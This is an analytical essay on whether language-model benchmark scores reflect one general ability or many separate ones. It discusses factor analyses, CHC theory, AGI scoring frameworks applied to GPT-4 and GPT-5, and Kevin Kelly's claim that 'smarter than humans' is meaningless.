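Large differences in release date can create the same kind of pattern as differences in size, and may have done so in Epoch's comparison. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the table was empty because old models lacked scores on new benchmarks and vice versa. His main analysis therefore uses only the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks he treats as central, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

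The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then predicted each model's score on each test from its release date and analysed only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations were positive, averaging 0.71. A general trend of improvement therefore explains only a small part of the factor. But models released in the same month can have very different budgets, and Krakauer could not also remove the effect of size because he had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models.

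He also argues that the factor has been weakening since developers began building models that reason at length and use tools. To show this, he split the models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four of the tests.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
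| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% is the paper's most striking figure and its least reliable. With only four models, even four unrelated tests would produce a first component of about 60% on average by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test this group statistically and calls its apparent second factor only suggestive. In the groups large enough to test, no second factor was stronger than chance would produce.

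He puts more weight on the earlier drop. When he added the science test, the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He considers this real divergence, since models released within a few months of each other have little trend in common. However, the difference between a correlation of 0.90 in one group of seven and 0.71 in another could easily be due to chance.

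Another of his analyses shows almost no decline. He started with the oldest models, added the others in order of release, and recalculated the first component each time. On the four tests, its share of the variance peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Krakauer replies that the old models stay in the sample and hide the change among the new ones. He is right, but his separate periods have the opposite problem. Models from a single period are more alike in budget, which weakens correlations even if nothing has changed inside the models. In the budget example, reducing the variance of $b$ from four times that of $u$ to equal that of $u$ lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5.

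The tests had also become too easy. Once the leading models all score above 90%, the small remaining differences may depend on a few ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. Krakauer himself writes that a saturated test, one that the leading models have almost mastered, is useless for factor analysis. Saturation may therefore explain some of the apparent decline.

### Do the skills trade off against each other?

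Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores, and seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. He takes this to mean that improving at some skills, such as knowledge, makes models worse at others, such as programming. If he were right, this would support the trade-off claim.

But removing the first component produces negative correlations almost automatically. Because Krakauer's five tests have nearly equal weights in that component, removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remaining numbers add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five equally variable tests, the average correlation has to be −1/4, and Krakauer's is −0.24.

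The remaining correlations include one of 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate science, and one of 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. These suggest two smaller groups of skills below the general factor, although the data cover only 19 models.

### Two possible worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* frames the dispute in terms of what developers have to do. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, imagines two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many unrelated abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all this work because customers want models with many skills. This is the budget example on a larger scale.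 Burnham notes that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

Burnham analysed the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, using only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, much less than in Krakauer's data. Burnham's benchmarks were more varied and included tests of vision, games and computer use. His figure may be too high, because he filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which tends to make scores look more consistent than they are.

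The second component, which Burnham calls "Claudiness", was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents, for example by doing office work or operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He takes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if raising one ability improved everything. But he notes that they might buy this data even if training on it also carried over well to other tasks.

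AI training has produced both narrow and broad skills. AlphaGo's skill at Go was no use for anything else, but early language models learned to predict fairly unselected web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks they hadn't been individually trained for.

### Unusual tests

Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures an unusual skill and that models have not seen in training. Scores on it should still correlate with general capability in the deep world, but not in the contingent world, because no developer would have invested in that skill.

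He sees two problems with this test. Outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. Benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known unusual tests may be a biased sample.

The scoring can also hide a relationship. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines cybersecurity tests, where the first component accounted for 95% of the variance. Two of the benchmarks included tasks that involved rating how serious a software vulnerability is, but their rankings of the same ten models had an agreement of only 0.29 out of a possible 1. The benchmarks had different rules for extracting and scoring the models' answers. If rankings from two tests of the same skill can differ this much, a low correlation on an unusual test is weak evidence of a separate ability.

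Haznitrama and colleagues used psychological tests close to what Burnham has in mind. Their overall results fit the deep world. The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, perhaps because visual puzzles depend on separate work by developers, but the sample was too small to establish this.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Another way to tell the worlds apart is to remove differences in how well developers have prepared their models for a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the test. They propose fine-tuning all the models on the same relevant data before comparing them.

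In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, according to Zhang's website (Zhang, 2026). Before the extra training, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, meaning that they ranked about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders.

After each model had received the same training for each benchmark, the rankings agreed much better. Zhang and colleagues describe the table of scores as "essentially rank one", meaning that multiplying one number for each model by one number for each test reproduces almost the whole table. For example, if two models have the numbers 0.5 and 0.8 and two tests have 60 and 90, the first model scores 30 and 45 and the second scores 48 and 72.

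*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect from a method that needs no training data for the task. The method brought the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together. This makes it less likely that the agreement comes only from teaching all the models the same material just before the test.

These results count against one version of the contingent world, in which models from richer developers do better on all benchmarks because they have had more practice for each one. If that were so, giving every model the same practice should have reduced the leaders' advantage and made the rankings agree less. Instead, the rankings agreed more, so uneven preparation seems to have been hiding a common factor.

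But the results don't show that the common factor is a single ability. In the budget example, equal preparation would mainly reduce $u$ and $v$, the parts of the scores specific to each skill. If their variance fell by 90%, the correlation would rise from 0.8 to 0.98, even though the two skills would still have nothing in common. The extra training didn't remove the effects of size and pretraining, the most expensive parts of a model. Zhang and colleagues also found near-perfect agreement among models of the same family, which often differ mainly in size.

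### Models with equal budgets

The budget example suggests a better experiment, which is to train many models of the same size on the same amount of data and vary only what the data contain. If one ability accounted for all the scores, a data mixture that made a model better at programming should also make it better at other tasks.

The experiments on code in pretraining come close to this. Among the six equal-sized models that Aryabumi and colleagues trained, programming ability and world knowledge were negatively related, although they rise together among models with different training budgets. But including some code slightly improved ordinary reasoning, which suggests that the skills were not completely separate. The models were small, and repeating the experiment with dozens of large ones would be extremely expensive.

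This evidence doesn't fit either of Burnham's worlds perfectly. Pretraining gives models abilities that many tests require, which is closer to Thomson's account than to a single general ability. Much of the remaining correlation probably comes from developers spending more on every skill at once. The general factor can therefore be a good guide to which of two models is better overall without showing that either has one ability behind all its skills.

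The difference matters for forecasts. In a deep world, a model that keeps improving at law and mathematics should also improve at designing AI systems, as the classic argument for an intelligence explosion assumes. In a contingent world, developers would have to pay for that skill too. Burnham expects that models in such a world would still improve at a wide range of tasks, but only while growth and investment let developers keep working on each one.

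## If intelligence has many dimensions, can a machine still be general?

Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is a set of many abilities. If he is right that there are many abilities, we can describe a mind with a number for each ability instead of a single number. Here are four imaginary minds.

| Mind | Memory | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
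| A | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| D | 99 | 5 | 10 |

Whether A or B is smarter depends on how much each ability matters. But C is better than both at everything, so it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. In mathematical terms, C *dominates* A and B, meaning it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one. When one dominates another, we can rank them without a single scale, as in the earlier comparison with professional baseball players.

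A mind can be general even if it can't be ranked against another. If a general mind needs at least 50 on every ability, then A, B and C are all general, even though A and B can't be ranked against each other. D is not general, although it has the best memory.

Dominance is a stricter standard than people normally use. A squirrel is better than any person at remembering where it buried its acorns, so no person dominates a squirrel. Most people would still say they are smarter than squirrels, because they are better at nearly everything else. A machine could be smarter than people in this looser sense and still be worse at a few things.

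### The odds of winning on every ability

Kelly could reply that dominance is too rare to matter. How rare it is depends on how strongly abilities correlate. Take two minds at random and compare them on ten abilities. If the abilities are unrelated, the first mind has an even chance of winning on each, so the probability that it wins on all ten is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

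If the abilities follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, as test scores roughly do in people, the probability is 1 in 11. The differences between the two minds then behave like the differences we get by drawing eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve and subtracting the eleventh from each of the other ten. Any two of those differences also correlate at 0.5, because half of the variance in each comes from the eleventh number. All ten are positive only if the eleventh number is the smallest, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest.

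These are the odds that the first mind dominates the second. The odds that either one dominates the other are twice as high, at 1 in 512 and 2 in 11. At a correlation of 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found among language models, one of the two would dominate about 38% of the time.

The odds also depend on how far apart the minds are. If the abilities have correlations of 0.5, a mind that is one standard deviation ahead in general ability scores higher on all ten abilities only about 6% of the time. With a lead of two standard deviations this rises to 44%, and with three to 84%. Having many dimensions therefore makes it hard to rank minds with similar general ability, but much less hard when one is far ahead.

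Kelly has two good replies. First, a machine is not a random draw from the human population, so its abilities may not go together as a person's do. Second, he expects hundreds of dimensions, and with 100 abilities and the same correlation, the chance of dominance falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 101. Dividing abilities more finely can only make dominance rarer, so the answer depends partly on how finely the person listing the abilities divides them.

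### How psychologists fit one factor and many abilities together

Psychologists also used to argue about whether people have one general ability or several separate ones. Most intelligence tests now follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which includes both. As Krakauer explains, the theory grew out of John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, which built on Raymond Cattell's earlier work.

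*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes the theory's three levels. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow skills, such as inductive reasoning and learning associations. The middle level consists of about 16 broad abilities, including working memory and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The top level is the general factor, which is more closely tied to some broad abilities than to others. Fluid reasoning usually has a high loading on it, and processing speed has a lower one.

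An example shows how the levels fit together. Suppose two vocabulary tests each have a loading of 0.8 on the broad ability of knowledge, a puzzle test has a loading of 0.8 on fluid reasoning, and knowledge and fluid reasoning have loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 on the general factor. The two vocabulary tests then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A vocabulary test and the puzzle test are connected only through the general factor, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46. That positive correlation between tests of different abilities is evidence of a general factor, and the higher correlation between tests of the same ability is evidence that the abilities are separate.

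Kelly treats these as competing views. He describes a person's mind as an ecosystem of different kinds of thinking, including deduction, induction, spatial logic, and short-term and long-term memory. The CHC theory includes nearly all of these, and people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others. The Technium essay calls the parts of a mind "co-dependent", which would help explain why they correlate.

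The theory describes how people differ but, as Reynolds points out, does not explain why their abilities are correlated. A machine built differently need not have the same structure. The theory does show that many abilities can coexist with a general factor, because people have both.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC theory to grade language models. By their definition, an AGI must be at least as versatile and skilled at thinking as a well-educated adult. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

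| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's profile is jagged. It has full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, which includes tasks as easy as recalling the name of someone introduced to it the day before. It holds text in working memory well but has trouble with sounds and images. It also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, such as a description of Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

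The table also shows that GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, scoring higher on seven abilities and the same on the other three. No weighting of the abilities could put GPT-4 ahead, so Kelly's claim that minds can't be ranked is wrong for this pair.

A well-educated adult seems to dominate GPT-5, but this is partly because the scale stops at the human standard. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), by one of the framework's creators and a colleague, says that models know far more than any person and that GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster. A scale without a ceiling would show each side ahead on some abilities. Many people would also fall short of the human standard, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree.

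Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, while people average 88.9%. They also report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text, which suggests the models have more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them. They think long-term memory is the exception and needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models. They note that developers now work around the problem by giving models very long prompts, which isn't practical over weeks or months.

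The profile is out of date, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably gain points for reasoning, given their scores on the ARC tests. Their gains for memory are harder to predict, because long prompts and outside databases count as workarounds under the framework.

### How much should one zero count?

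Adding up the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90 out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that such a system would have a kind of amnesia if the zero were for storing memories. They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. They weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

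Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires competence at every essential ability. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$. When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, weak abilities count for more. At $p = 0$ it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root. Fourati's own measure is the mean of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

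| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

(He gives GPT-5's total as 58, one point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues do.)

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends mostly on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39, and nobody can measure a model's memory precisely enough to tell one millionth from 1%. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise by three points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

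GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and Fourati supports his measure by noting that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to match.

A more basic objection is that general intelligence can't require competence at every item on this list. A blind person would get zero for vision and therefore a geometric mean of zero, but blindness does not take away general intelligence. A defender could answer that memory is different from vision because so many other abilities depend on memory.

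Reynolds makes roughly this argument. He writes that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas one that stores nothing cannot build on its experience. He therefore wants to give more weight to abilities that the others depend on more, based partly on their loadings on the human general factor. But his example weights contradict this argument by lowering memory storage from 10% to 7%, while reasoning gets 14%. With these weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 64. The human loadings are a poor guide here because they reflect only differences between people, and nearly everyone can store memories.

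His other proposal is better. He would teach a system something, end the session, and test it later without access to the earlier conversation. This measures the missing ability directly, without requiring anyone to decide how much it should count relative to mathematics.

### People and models on four scales

Epoch's Capabilities Index gives each model one number, which works fairly well for comparing language models with each other but badly when people are included. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale therefore can't rank people and these models correctly on both tests.

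A reanalysis of Epoch's data in September 2026 therefore modelled each test-taker as having four abilities. The test-takers included groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. For each benchmark, the reanalysis took a weighted sum of the abilities and used an S-shaped curve like Epoch's to convert it into an expected score. The analysts held back some scores, and four abilities predicted them much better than one did, which supports Kelly's premise.

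| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level biology and chemistry | Above every human group |
| Long tasks | Software projects and freelance work | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Older question-answering tests | Common-sense and reading questions | Unknown, because nobody ran these tests on the newest models |

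The second row probably overstates the models' scientific ability. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But the test rewards recall across all of chemistry, and each chemist knows only part of the field, so the scores are weak evidence about who would do better research.

The analysis also had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six for each test-taker. With so many scores missing, repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities until the analysts assumed that new models usually improve on earlier models in the same family, and that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists at *every* ability. Because of the second assumption, the results can't be evidence that some groups of people dominate others. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those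 runs the best models were still below average adults on abstract puzzles.

The number of dimensions depends on who takes the tests. Krakauer estimates it for language models from how evenly the variance is spread over the components. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of component $k$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The effective number of dimensions across five tests is 1 if they all measure the same thing and 5 if they are unrelated. It rose from about 1.2 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 1.6 for those released in the next six months. Both groups were very small, so the rise may be due to chance, but even 1.6 is much closer to one dimension than to five. Krakauer suggests thinking of animals and machines as having abilities in different parts of a larger space. This view fits the evidence better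 than either a single scale of intelligence or hundreds of unrelated abilities.

### The jagged frontier at work

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a field experiment in 2023. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and let some of them use GPT-4. On a set of 18 tasks, such as developing an idea for a new shoe, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On another task, which required combining figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

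The frontier is the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. The researchers called it jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can be on opposite sides of it. This makes it hard to predict from a model's successes where it will fail.

In 2025, some of the same researchers reported a later experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. People working alone with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. The AI also helped technical and commercial staff produce proposals that drew on both fields. For these employees, the model's breadth was useful despite its weaknesses.

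More recent benchmark scores don't settle how jagged the newest models are. Fable 5.2 did much better on computer tasks than on freelance projects, but people might also find the freelance projects harder. Measuring jaggedness fairly requires comparing people and models on the same tasks.

Calling a machine's abilities "jagged" also measures them against human abilities. People would look uneven on a list of tasks made up mostly of recalling obscure facts and reading thousands of pages an hour. The human standard is still reasonable, since people want to know whether AI can do what they do. But unless a machine's weaknesses are so severe or so numerous that it is not general at all, an uneven profile shows only that it is general in a different way from people.

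### Which part of Kelly's claim survives?

Kelly's premise holds up fairly well. Intelligence involves several abilities that are at least partly separate, and no single scale correctly ranks people and language models on every kind of test. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes current AI as "superhuman in some ways; but subhuman in others". This is close to what Kelly expected, and the models' weakness at physical work also fits his view. His forecast that no single entity will do everything better than people has held so far too.

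A machine that exceeded people on every ability anyone cared to list would clearly be smarter than them, so his conclusion that "smarter than humans" is meaningless is wrong. The many dimensions of intelligence make such a machine harder to achieve, but they don't rule it out. The phrase can also be meaningful for a machine that does worse than people at a few things, as the squirrel example shows.

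A machine could be general even if intelligence has many dimensions. How general it is depends on how many abilities it has at a useful level, which is easier to find out if we list the abilities separately. By this test, GPT-5 was much more general than GPT-4, though neither came close to having all ten abilities. Todd accepts that calling a recent model an AGI would highlight how much more general it is than earlier systems, but he thinks the name is confusing because people usually use it to mean an AI that is more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks.

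Many of the consequences that worried Kelly's opponents do not require dominance either. A machine that was excellent at designing AI systems could speed up AI research even if it was bad at music and could not recognise a face, though it would still need every ability that the research requires. If long projects depend on remembering what went wrong last month, a machine that scored zero for storing memories could be limited more by that than by any other weakness.
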